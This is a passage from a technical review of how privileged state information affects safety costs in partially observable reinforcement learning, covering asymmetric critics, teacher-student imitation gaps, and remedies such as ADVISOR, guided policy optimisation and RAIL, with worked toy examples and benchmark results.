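\ge\ &\max_a\sum_s b(s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\max_\alpha\alpha(s')\Big]\\
\ge\ &\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\max_\alpha\sum_{s,s'}b(s)\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\Pr(o\mid s',a)\,\alpha(s')\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

In the top line, the agent may pick a different action in every state. In the middle line, it must pick one action for all states. In the bottom line, it must also pick one plan for each observation it might receive, instead of one for each state it might reach. Each restriction lowers the value or leaves it unchanged.

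The proof uses the same set of plans on all three lines, so strictly it compares only a single step of the calculation from a shared starting estimate. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) proves the same one-step comparison and shows that the inequality also holds for the final values, because repeating either calculation shrinks the differences between estimates and preserves their order. The theorem is therefore true for rewards.

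Huang and colleagues interpret it to mean that privileged information yields better policies, because the privileged value is higher. They also infer that ordinary constrained POMDPs "tend to underestimate future safety risks", because they compute cost values in the same way as reward values, so the expected cost is lower or equal without privileged information than with it.

### A ceiling on reward

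The privileged value is an old quantity in planning. Hauskrecht calls it the MDP approximation, after the Markov decision process, the version of the problem in which the agent sees the state, and traces the idea to work by Åström in 1965. A close relative is QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*:

$$V_{\text{QMDP}}(b)=\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a),$$

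where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally with full sight afterwards. Under QMDP the agent chooses one action in ignorance and then sees everything. Under the ACPOMDP formula it sees everything before it chooses at all, so this is the looser bound: $V_{\text{sym}}\le V_{\text{QMDP}}\le V_{\text{asym}}$.

Both are upper bounds on what an agent with limited sight can earn, and it may not be able to reach them. At the fork, an agent that can see whether there is a pit always takes the corridor when it is clear. When there is a pit, it can still enter half the time without exceeding the limit of 0.1. It earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 9.6, while the best policy that has to look earns 9.1. The difference of 0.5 comes from not seeing the pit, and privileged training doesn't remove it. Such training can help only by speeding up learning, which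 the theorem does not address.

The multiplier on cost also differs between the two problems. The all-seeing agent avoids one unit of cost by taking the detour when there is a pit, which gives up 4 units of reward, so its multiplier should be 4, while the deployed policy's should be 9. If a designer computed the multiplier from the fully observed problem and kept it fixed at 4, blind entry would score 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 and looking would score 8.2. The deployed policy would then always enter blind and incur twice the permitted cost.

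Acting on these bounds can also distort the choice to gather information. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) write in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* that actions which help to identify the state are always suboptimal under both bounds. Hauskrecht more carefully notes that a QMDP controller may sometimes choose them. The fork is an example. At a price of 10, QMDP scores blind entry at 8 and looking at 8.2, so it chooses to look. The score for looking is correct because looking does reveal the state.

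But QMDP gives the same credit to any action that delays the choice. Suppose the agent can also wait for a step, which lowers its reward by 0.5 and reveals nothing. QMDP values waiting at 9.2 − 0.5 = 8.7, as if the pit would become visible in the meantime, so the agent waits. Its belief hasn't changed, so it waits again. Hauskrecht bounds the loss for a controller that looks one step ahead and uses an upper bound on the value of all later steps. If the upper bound and some lower bound differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every belief, the controller's return falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $11\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.9$.

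### Two lanes and one hazard

The claim about risk has a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues give no separate formula for cost and say only that it is equivalent to the one for reward. The reward formula takes a maximum over actions, so the equivalent for cost, taken literally, gives the expected cost of an agent that tries to incur as much cost as possible, whereas agents try to keep cost down.

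Suppose a car must take one of two lanes. One lane, chosen with equal probability, contains a hazard that incurs a cost of 1, and the car cannot observe beforehand which lane it is. If the state is known, the largest possible expected cost is 1, because the agent can steer into the hazard every time. If the state is hidden, an agent trying to hit the hazard succeeds only half the time, so the largest expected cost is 0.5. This is the theorem's inequality applied to cost. It is correct, but it means only that an agent that sees the full state could do more damage on purpose.

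For an agent that tries to be safe, we take the minimum cost instead of the maximum. This cost is 0 when the agent knows the state, because it always picks the clear lane, but 0.5 when the state is hidden, whatever the agent does.

| Expected cost in the two-lane case | State known | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smallest possible | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any fixed policy that acts on observations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

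The bottom row is the relevant one for an existing policy. If the policy takes the left lane with probability $q$, its cost is $q$ when the hazard is on the left and $1-q$ when it is on the right. The average is 0.5 for every $q$, the same as the cost computed directly from the belief. Knowing the state changes the estimate for each run but not the average, as with the unbiased critics.

*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) gives the general result that, when an agent wants to keep a quantity small, hiding the state can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged, because the agent then has fewer policies to choose from. An optimal-cost estimate that assumes the state is known can therefore understate the danger to a cautious policy.

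They also show when the minimum stays the same. In their three-by-three grid, an agent starts at random on one of eight squares and must reach the ninth. With full sight it needs 2.25 steps on average. Sensors on just two well-chosen squares allow the same average, with the agent moving down on those squares and right everywhere else. With sensors on a different pair of squares, the best average is 2.75. The minimum stays the same only if the agent's observations distinguish the states that require different actions. In the two-lane case they don't, and hidden hazards are dangerous for the same reason.

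Replacing the maximum with a minimum in the cost formula would not fix the framework either, because the reward and cost estimates would then describe different policies. At the fork, the highest reward is 10 in both states, since the agent collects it even if it falls into the pit. The lowest cost is 0 in both states, since the detour is always open. A designer who combined these estimates would expect a reward of 10 at no cost, but no policy achieves that, even if it can see the hidden state.

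The constrained problem itself favours neither direction. At the fork, the best policy within the limit has a cost of exactly 0.1 whether or not it can see the pit, because reaching the limit is optimal in both cases. Zaccaria and colleagues note that, for their own approximation, bounding the error in each policy's value is not enough to compare two constrained optima, since the approximation also changes which policies are within the limit.

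### What the implemented critics estimate

Huang and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to give their critics privileged information, but the critics in their code estimate a different quantity from the one in the theorem. Each critic receives the internal states of both the privileged and the camera-based world models, while the policy acts only on the camera-based state. The training target is the current policy's expected return over 15 imagined steps, in which the policy picks every action without privileged information, and it contains no maximum over actions. These are state-and-history critics, the type in the bottom row of the table. If they underestimate cost, the cause is an error in the learned models or in the fit, not the theorem. The method may work well, and its benchmark results do not depend on the claim about risk.

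One part of the theory holds up well, which is the saving in representation. An exact planner stores the value of a belief as a set of plans, each with one number per state, and takes the best plan for the belief at hand. If $|\Gamma_{t-1}|$ plans cover the last $t-1$ steps, then covering $t$ steps can take as many as

$$|\Gamma_t|=|A|\,|\Gamma_{t-1}|^{|O|}$$

plans, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|O|$ the number of observations. With two actions and three observations, the count goes from 2 to 16 to 8,192 to about 1.1 trillion in four steps. Planners discard plans that are never best, so this is a worst case, but the growth is the main obstacle to exact solutions. The fully observed value needs only one number per state, however long the task lasts.

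That compact table belongs to the optimum of an easier problem, but a slightly weaker form of the saving carries over to the right problem. The value of a fixed policy with finite memory needs one number for each pair of a state and a memory setting, and Hauskrecht notes that these numbers come from solving a system of linear equations. Two states and ten memory settings require 20 numbers. A critic that receives both the state and the policy's memory has a target of this kind, which is a good reason to expect it to learn faster than a critic that must infer the state from the history. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that the critic will need fewer updates. That is plausible, but their lemma is about the number of plans in an exact planner, not the number of training steps a neural network needs.

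### Checking the limit against the deployed policy

An optimistic cost estimate, one that is never too high, can safely rule out plans because if it exceeds the limit, the true cost does too. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, use such an estimate of risk to discard branches of a plan. The fully observed minimum cost can be used the same way, since if an agent that sees every hazard cannot meet the limit, no deployed policy can.

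Passing that test does not show that a policy is safe. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives a small example in which the permitted risk is 2/3. The search stops early, and the planner counts the unexplored part as having no risk, so it can choose an action whose true risk is at least 3/4. The paper avoids this by starting from a risk of 1 and lowering the estimate only as the search finds enough safe outcomes. In this example the state is visible throughout and the risk is underestimated because the search is unfinished, but assuming that a hidden state is known has the same effect.

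In the two-lane case, suppose the designer sets the limit at 0.3. The fully observed minimum is 0, so the limit looks easy to meet, but every policy the car can run costs 0.5. If the multiplier is updated using measured cost, it rises by $0.2\eta$ at every update without settling, which at least alerts the designer. If it is updated using the fully observed optimum, it falls to zero and training stops penalising cost. The car needs a better sensor or permission to stop, because no choice of multiplier can bring its cost below 0.5.

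Designers should therefore judge feasibility and set cost limits from complete simulated runs in which the deployed policy has only the observations and memory it will have in use, while the simulator measures the cost. Training a policy under the same restrictions to minimise cost alone gives a realistic idea of how low the limit can go. They should test the saved version that will go onto the robot rather than rely on an average over training.

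The number of runs also limits the precision of a safety estimate. At the fork, an average cost of 0.1 over 1,000 runs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.12, so if a policy's measured cost is exactly at the limit, its true cost may well be above it. If a hazard is rare and 1,000 runs produce no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

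## Theory and small test problems: why copying an all-seeing teacher can be unsafe

If a teacher bases its actions on something the student will never see, the student cannot reproduce them. The policy it learns instead can exceed a cost limit that the teacher always stays within.

### The student learns an average

To train a student, designers usually collect situations in simulation and record the probability $\pi_T(a\mid s)$ that the teacher gives each action in the true state. They then adjust the student's probabilities $\pi_S(a\mid h)$ to match. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy. Over all training examples that share a history $h$, it equals

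$$-\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\sum_a\pi_T(a\mid s)\log\pi_S(a\mid h),$$

where $\mu(s\mid h)$ is the share of those examples in which the true state is $s$. The student's term does not contain $s$, so the sum over states affects only the teacher's term:

$$-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid h)\log\pi_S(a\mid h),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\,\pi_T(a\mid s).$$

This is smallest when the two distributions are equal. The best student therefore plays $\bar\pi$, the teacher's action probabilities averaged over the states that fit the history. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, state this result as a proposition and call the difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. Later papers measure the gap as the performance the student loses. More data or a larger network won't close the gap, because $\bar\pi$ is already the best student's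 policy.

Other losses produce other averages. A student that minimises the squared error of a steering angle learns the mean of the teacher's angles. If the teacher steers left or right around a hidden obstacle, depending on which side is open, the mean may be straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

The weights $\mu(s\mid h)$ equal the belief when the histories come from the student's own runs. They can differ when the teacher acts during data collection, because its earlier moves reveal what it saw. Suppose the agent at the fork must first turn towards the corridor and then step in. The teacher turns only if the corridor is clear, so in its recordings every turn is followed by a safe entry. The student therefore learns to always enter after turning, even though its own turn provides no information about the pit.

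The DAgger method corrects the weights. It runs the student, labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, adds these labelled situations to the data and trains the student again. The weights then approach the belief, but the student still learns an average.

### Copying the teacher at the fork

At the fork, a teacher that can see the pit and must keep its cost at zero takes the corridor when it is clear and the detour otherwise. Its average reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Its student can't tell the two cases apart, so it takes the corridor 80% of the time whether or not there is a pit. The student's average reward is also 9.2, because the corridor's reward is 10 in either case, but its average cost is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, above the limit of 0.1. If the engineer makes the student always take its more likely action, it always enters the corridor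 and its average cost rises to 0.2.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher held to zero cost | 9.2 | 0 |
| Student that copies its probabilities | 9.2 | 0.16 |
| Student that takes the likelier action | 10 | 0.2 |
| Teacher that uses the whole limit | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Student that copies its probabilities | 9.6 | 0.18 |
| Best deployable policy within the limit | 9.1 | 0.1 |

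Someone who compared only rewards would conclude that the first student had copied its teacher perfectly. The cost differs because it depends on whether the agent enters at the wrong time. Let $c(s)$ be the cost of entering in state $s$ and $e(s)$ the teacher's probability of entering. The student's extra cost is then

$$\Big(\sum_s b(s)c(s)\Big)\Big(\sum_s b(s)e(s)\Big)-\sum_s b(s)c(s)e(s),$$

which is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.16 for the first teacher. This is the covariance between danger and entry with its sign reversed. A teacher that enters equally often with and without a pit passes on its cost unchanged. A teacher that uses its sight to avoid pits has a lower cost, and the student loses all of that advantage. Making the teacher more careful doesn't help when its own cost is already zero.

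The training signal also omits the size of the cost. If the cost of falling into the pit were 1,000 instead of 1, this teacher would act the same way, and so would its student.

The student never learns to look, because looking is never the teacher's best action. With a penalty of 10 per unit of cost, the actions score as follows, assuming the agent chooses correctly after looking.

| Action at the fork | No pit | Pit | Average over the belief |
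|---|---|---|---|
| Enter without looking | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Look, then choose | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |

Looking comes second in both states, yet it has the highest average.

DAgger cannot teach the student to look, because the teacher's label at the fork is always "enter" or "detour". If the student happens to look during training, the teacher's labels afterwards are consistent with what it saw, so the student does learn to enter a clear corridor and avoid one with a pit.

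Further reinforcement learning after imitation may not fix this either. A policy that almost never looks gets almost no evidence that looking helps. If fine-tuning adjusts only the balance between the corridor and the detour, the Lagrange multiplier settles at 20, where both score 6. The student then enters the corridor half the time, and its cost falls to the limit of 0.1, but its reward is only 8 instead of the 9.1 it could have earned.

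### Small errors and rare hazards

Imitation studies often report how closely the student matches the teacher, but the match can be very close even when the student has learned nothing about a rare hazard.

Suppose only one corridor in 1,000 has a pit. The teacher takes the detour there and enters the other 999. A student that always enters matches the teacher's choice 99.9% of the time but falls into every pit. If each fall has a cost of 1,000, the student's expected cost is 1 per run, ten times the limit, while the teacher's is zero. The same can happen within one long run. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions on each drive, and at one of them the teacher would brake for a hidden cyclist. A car that gets only that decision wrong also matches its teacher 99.9% of the time, but it hits a cyclist on every drive.

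The imitation loss is no better at revealing the danger. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. At the original fork, the best possible student has an average divergence of 0.50 from its teacher. With one pit in 1,000, the divergence falls to 0.008, about 60 times smaller, while the share of pits that the student enters rises from 80% to 99.9%.

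A known theorem does limit how much a student can lose. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, use it to motivate their method. They state it for reward, but it also covers cost if one treats cost as negative reward. If $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the average divergence over the situations the teacher visits, and no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, then

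$$V_c(\pi_S)-V_c(\pi_T)\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c_{\max}=1$, a divergence of 0.008 gives a bound of about 25, although no policy's total cost can exceed 10. For this bound to guarantee that the student's cost is at most 0.1 above the teacher's, the divergence would have to be below about one eight-millionth. With $c_{\max}=1{,}000$, the divergence would have to be a million times smaller than that.

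### Lighthouses, doors and tigers

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the average with a puzzle called 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only $i$ squares in each direction. Its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn round if the goal isn't there.

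Far from both ends, half the copied student's training labels are "left" and half are "right", so it moves at random at each step until it sees an end. With $N=10$ and $i=1$, the teacher needs 10 steps and the best student plan needs 19 on average. The random walk takes an average of 81 steps to see an end and another 10 to reach the goal. The puzzle has no hazards, but if each step carried some risk, the longer walk would be more dangerous.

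They also trained students on a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. For each pairing, they trained 25 students by behaviour cloning (copying the teacher's actions) and measured each student's episode length over 200 random episodes. Students were close to optimal when the teacher saw as far as they did. They were much slower when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the largest differences in sight did not always produce the slowest students.

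Their other puzzle, Poisoned Doors, shows how copying can make later learning harder. One door always gives a reward of 1, but only after the agent enters a long code that it must discover for itself. One of the remaining doors gives 2 and the others give −2. Only the teacher knows which is which, and it goes straight to the door that gives 2. With four doors, its student opens one of the three uncoded doors at random and gets −0.67 on average. The best plan without the teacher's knowledge is to learn the code and get 1, but the student never sees the teacher use the code door. An agent that starts from the copied policy must unlearn it and then find the code by trial and error.

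*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses two smaller examples. One is TigerDoor, which has the same problem as the fork but no safety cost. The agent earns a reward of 1 for picking the correct one of two doors, and it can first listen to learn which door is correct, which lowers its reward by 0.1. The teacher already sees the correct door, so it never listens. A student that copies the teacher doesn't listen either, so it has to guess and earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.9.

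Their second example removes the option to listen and gives a reward of 2 for choosing correctly when the left door is correct, but only 1 when the right door is. The copied student still picks each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, while always choosing left would earn 1. Copying fails here even though there is no information to gather, because the teacher's labels show which door is correct but not how large the reward is, just as the labels at the fork don't show how bad a fall is.

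### When copying works

Cai and colleagues prove that copying can fail even with unlimited data and sensors that carry some information about the state. Their counterexample has only two states, two observations, two actions and one decision. The copied policy can fall short of the best one by almost $(1-\gamma_o)/4$, where $\gamma_o$ is the fraction in their observability condition and measures how well observations separate beliefs. At $\gamma_o=0.5$ the loss is almost 0.125, where the largest possible reward is 1. The loss disappears at $\gamma_o=1$, where each observation identifies the state.

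They also identify a condition under which copying works, the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the initial state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. An agent that starts with the right state and updates it correctly then always knows where it is. Three familiar types of problem meet the condition:

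- the starting state and every transition are fixed, however noisy the observations are;
- no two states can produce the same observation;
- some stretch of recent observations and actions always identifies the state, even if nobody knows in advance how long a stretch is needed.

Under this condition, Cai and colleagues' method trains the teacher in the fully observed problem and separately trains a decoder to predict the state from the previous state, the action and the observation. The student uses the decoder to predict the state, then acts as the teacher would in that state. They prove that the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

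They also bound the effect of decoding mistakes. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the probability of any mistake during an episode of $H$ steps is at most $\epsilon$ when the teacher acts, the student loses at most $H\epsilon$ in reward. The same argument applies to costs in that range. For this bound to guarantee a cost increase of at most 0.1 over a 100-step episode, the decoder must make no mistakes in at least 99.9% of episodes.

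The fork fails the condition at the first step because the first view does not reveal the pit. The condition would hold if every run began with a look. The condition therefore distinguishes a pit the robot saw earlier, which a student with memory can handle, from one it has never seen, which the student cannot decode.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a less demanding condition. The teacher can depend on the hidden state as long as the student's observation determines how the teacher will act. A teacher that always takes the detour meets this condition even though the pit remains hidden. Most remedies therefore try to change the teacher. A designer can manually limit the teacher to the student's field of view, but that requires knowing in advance which information the student can recover.

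### Copying only what the student can predict

The tests of the general remedies measure reward, success or episode length. None tracks a separate cost or sets a cost limit, so the results show how much performance a student recovers but not whether it would satisfy a constraint.

Weihs and colleagues leave the teacher alone and decide case by case whether the student should copy it. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy that does nothing but imitate, using the student's observations. Where that policy predicts the teacher's action well, the student copies the teacher, and elsewhere it learns from reward. In each situation the imitation loss gets the weight

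$$w(s)=\exp\big(-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T,\pi_{\mathrm{aux}})(s)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the extra policy and $\alpha$ a constant. The reward-based loss gets the weight $1-w(s)$.

At the fork, this weighting almost discards the "detour" labels while keeping many of the "enter" labels. The extra policy learns the 80/20 average, so it predicts "enter" well and "detour" badly. With $\alpha=4$, the weight on imitation is 0.8⁴ = 0.41 when the corridor is clear and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 when it has a pit. Of the imitation signal that remains, 99.9% favours the corridor, compared with 80% under plain copying. The reward-based part can counteract this only if it penalizes cost heavily enough. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that would avoid the problem, which is to use the largest divergence among all states that look the same to the student. Both cases would then get a weight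 of 0.0016.

ADVISOR did well in the published tests on thirteen tasks. In Poisoned Doors it earned the full reward of 1, while imitation alone scored −0.59, imitation combined with reinforcement learning −0.17, and reinforcement learning alone 0. In a grid crossed by rivers of lava, the best ADVISOR variant scored 0.96 out of 1 and imitation 0.88. In one harder version of that grid, ADVISOR scored 0.80 and every other method scored zero. In a realistic indoor simulator where the agent must reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the agent had to find a type of object, however, reinforcement learning did slightly better, at 31.6% to ADVISOR's 29.9%.

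### Teachers that adapt to their students

In 2021, Warrington and colleagues proposed A2D, a method that trains the teacher for the student's benefit. Weihs and colleagues describe it as training the two jointly so that the teacher adapts. In the version Li and colleagues ran, the student acts in the environment, a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses those runs to improve the teacher, and the student copies the improved teacher.

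The aim is a teacher whose copy performs well. In the fork example with a penalty of 10, the all-seeing teacher scores 9.2, but its copy scores only 9.2 − 1.6 = 7.6. A teacher that looks first scores 8.2, and so does its copy, which makes it the better choice despite its lower score. Li and colleagues used A2D as a baseline and reported that baselines of this kind generally earned less reward than their own method on noisy control tasks.

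Messikommer and colleagues instead fine the teacher for being unpredictable. At each step, the teacher's reward is

$$r(s,a)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s),\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the fine. Training repeats three phases. First, the teacher acts and collects the reward minus the fine. It then updates its network in two ways: it learns to avoid situations where the student would act differently, and the divergence also pulls its action probabilities directly towards the student's. In the last phase, the student learns from a sample of the teacher's experience for which the simulator has also produced camera images.

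Rendering an image at every step would be slow, so a third network, the proxy student, estimates the student's actions from the true state. All three networks share the final layer, which turns internal features into actions and is trained only on the task reward.

The divergence penalty can make looking worthwhile, but it does not measure danger. With a weight of 10 on cost, the all-seeing plan scores 9.2 before a penalty of $0.50\beta$, where 0.50 is the average divergence between the teacher and its best copy. Looking scores 8.2 with no penalty, so it beats the all-seeing plan once $\beta$ exceeds 2, though partly mixed plans remain better than looking until $\beta$ reaches about 13. If cost has no weight, the best plan is to enter every time, which earns 10 and is perfectly predictable. The method therefore needs a separate cost signal to make the predictable behaviour safe.

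In the first of three tests, a maze of lava and safe path cells lay between the start and the goal. The teacher could tell lava from path, but the student saw both only as occupied cells. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and a version without the penalty all failed. The teacher trained with the penalty learned to walk around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run. Stepping into lava subtracted only 0.1 from the reward, but it also ended the run, so the agent missed the reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

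In the second test, a small simulated drone had to fly past four pillars. The teacher knew the distance to each pillar, while the student had only a forward-facing camera. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, so the drone could see an area before entering it. Students succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 5% for behaviour cloning, 8% for DAgger and 38% for the same method without the penalty. Most of the gain over plain copying therefore came from other parts of the method. More than half the students' flights still failed, although the teachers succeeded over 98% of the time.

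In the last test, a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera. The penalty raised the student's success rate from 61% to 88%, and the rate ranged from 77% to 95% across different penalty sizes. Every teacher succeeded in all its runs, so the teachers' results would not have revealed the students' failures.

Li and colleagues keep the teacher close to the student throughout training. They call the teacher a guider and the student a learner, and repeat four steps:

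1. The guider, which sees the true state, collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider slightly.
3. The learner copies the improved guider.
4. The guider's policy returns to the learner's.

The last step distinguishes this from ordinary copying. In the two-door example without listening, both policies start at 50% for each door. Suppose one update moves the guider's probability of choosing left to 70% when left is correct and to 40% when right is correct, with the changes proportional to the rewards of 2 and 1. The learner copies the average, which is 55%. The guider then also moves to 55%, and the next round starts from there. Over repeated rounds, the learner drifts towards always choosing left, which is the best policy for an agent that cannot see the answer.

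The fork works the same way. Each small update depends on how much better or worse an action is in each state, so the average still reflects the size of the rewards and costs. With a cost weight of 10, looking has the highest average score, so its probability can rise even though it is never the best action for an agent that sees the pit. Li and colleagues prove that, with a standard family of updates, the learner improves as it would under direct reinforcement learning if the teacher is reset exactly to the learner's policy. The proof concerns reward, but it would also cover a cost penalty with a fixed weight.

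In practice, the guider returns only approximately to the learner's policy. The implementations use a penalty or a cutoff to keep it close, because a guider that is slightly ahead collects better experience. This gap makes the learner's safety harder to measure from the guider's runs. Suppose the guider at the fork enters 70% of the time when the corridor is clear and 50% of the time when there is a pit. Its cost is exactly at the limit of 0.1, so a Lagrange multiplier updated from its runs would not rise. The learner copies the average of 66%, which gives it a cost of 0.132, almost a third over the limit, even though the average divergence between the two policies is only about 0.014.

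In both door puzzles, every version of the method found the best policy, including one in which the learner only copied. Li and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots, giving the learners noisy sensor readings and no velocities. The guided learners generally earned more reward than learners trained with an asymmetric critic, while students of fixed, pre-trained teachers did well on only two robots and got worse as the noise increased. The guided learners also usually led on 15 memory tasks, but on one hard memory task they did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute this to a memory that lost information and a margin that let the guider get too far ahead.

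### A shared representation

The last remedy removes private information from the teacher's input. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) introduced the method, and *RAIL* extends it. One network compresses the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another compresses the student's. A single policy acts on the teacher's numbers during training and on the student's at deployment.

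The compression networks learn from pairs of observations of the same moment. A contrastive loss trains them to give similar numbers to the two observations in a pair and different numbers to observations from different moments. The position of a pit that only the teacher can see doesn't help match the pairs, so the networks tend to drop it. A second loss brings the paired numbers even closer, and a third discourages changes that would alter the current policy's actions.

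Reinforcement learning then trains the policy but is not allowed to change the compression networks. If it could, it would reintroduce private information, because that information helps the teacher get more reward. When Mammadov and colleagues removed this restriction in *RAIL*, the student's success rate on one task fell from 100% to 28%, while the teacher still succeeded every time.

*RAIL* was tested on four tasks. In Corners, the agent must find a target in one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring square, but the student sees only the three in front of the agent. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers boxes in a room. The student relies on a camera, while the teacher has the boxes' coordinates. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated robot runs, and the student sees only the right half of each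 image. The table gives the student's success rate for the first three tasks and its total reward for the last.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Fine on unpredictable actions | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| *RAIL* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
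| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

Two further experiments support the view that hidden information caused the failures. When the students received the same information as the teachers, all the copying methods matched or approached the teachers' performance. Mammadov and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict the target corner from the compressed teacher observation. It was right 25.4% of the time, no better than guessing among four corners, though it predicted the agent's position perfectly.

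Ordinary reinforcement learning also solved the two grid tasks, so *RAIL* outperformed learning without a teacher only in the tasks with images. The results may also depend on implementation details. The earlier paper used separate compression networks and reported perfect success in its TunnelVision task, but when *RAIL* replaced its partly shared networks with separate ones, its success in that task fell to 60%.

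Both papers include collisions in the reward. In *RAIL*'s TunnelVision, a collision subtracts 1 and ends the run, so a success rate of 1.00 means collisions were at most very rare. A lower rate does not show how often the student crashed, because a student can also fail by running out of time. In CollectHealth, a collision counts as zero success even if the agent already collected some boxes.

At the fork, the method would give the teacher the right problem, because the pit's position would be missing from its input until it looked. With a suitable penalty on cost, the teacher would have to learn to look. Two features could weaken this for hidden hazards. First, the policy acts on one observation or a few recent frames, so a pit that has left the student's view counts as private information even though a student with longer memory could know about it. Second, reinforcement learning, and therefore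 the cost signal, cannot change the compression networks. If a visible hazard is too rare to help much in matching pairs, the networks might discard the information about it, and no penalty on cost would restore it. Mammadov and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher learns.

### The same failure in language models

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar failure in language models. The teacher is a copy of the student that also receives the worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities. Students trained this way sometimes skip steps they need, and one cited a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Zhang's remedy gives one teacher only the first half of the solution and adds a scaled-down correction from a teacher that has all of it. This reduced such leaks by 21.7% and raised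 average scores by 2.3 points over copying the fully informed teacher. The tests measured leaks and correct answers but did not measure safety.

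## Simulated benchmarks that count safety costs

To test whether privileged information makes a policy safer, an experiment must record cost separately from reward and set a limit on cost. Huang and colleagues did both in testing PIGDreamer on two sets of simulated tasks, Safety-Gymnasium and Guard. They compared PIGDreamer with a student that copied a teacher that saw the true state, with two other world-model methods that use privileged information, and with SafeDreamer, an earlier method that receives only the reward and cost labels from the true state.

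### How the benchmarks charge cost

The name of a Safety-Gymnasium task gives the robot, the job and the difficulty. In PointGoal2, a small robot called Point drives to one goal after another at difficulty level 2. Besides hazard areas, pillars and vases, some tasks have moving objects called gremlins. When the robot reaches a goal, the next goal appears somewhere else and the rest of the layout stays the same, so a robot with memory can avoid hazards it can no longer see.

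When Ji and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on reward alone, its average cost per episode ranged from 58 to 159 on the five tasks that Huang and colleagues later used. Ji and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 for their constrained algorithms. Algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier swung between very safe and very unsafe behaviour more than an alternative that applies the limit inside each policy update. The multiplier at the fork also tended to alternate between two policies.

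*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes hazards that pursue the robot, and robots with more joints. In its GoalAnt8Hazards task, a four-legged robot must reach goals among eight fixed hazards. GoalAnt8Ghosts replaces these with eight "ghosts", which follow the same cost rule but move slowly towards the robot. For every type of robot, an agent trained on reward alone incurred a higher cost with ghosts than with fixed hazards. Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit at zero in their tests, and most of the constrained methods struggled to reach it.

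In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy received only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from a camera on the robot, but the simulator also counted safety costs from hazards outside the picture.

### Two world models and one policy

PIGDreamer builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and then trains the policy on imagined runs inside it. PIGDreamer learns two world models, a camera model and a privileged model. At each step, both predict their next internal state from the previous state and the action. The camera model then corrects its prediction using the image, and the privileged model corrects its own using simulator data.

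The richer state that the camera model learns to match, which Huang and colleagues call the oracle state, starts from the camera model's prediction and corrects it with both the image and the privileged data. The alignment loss is

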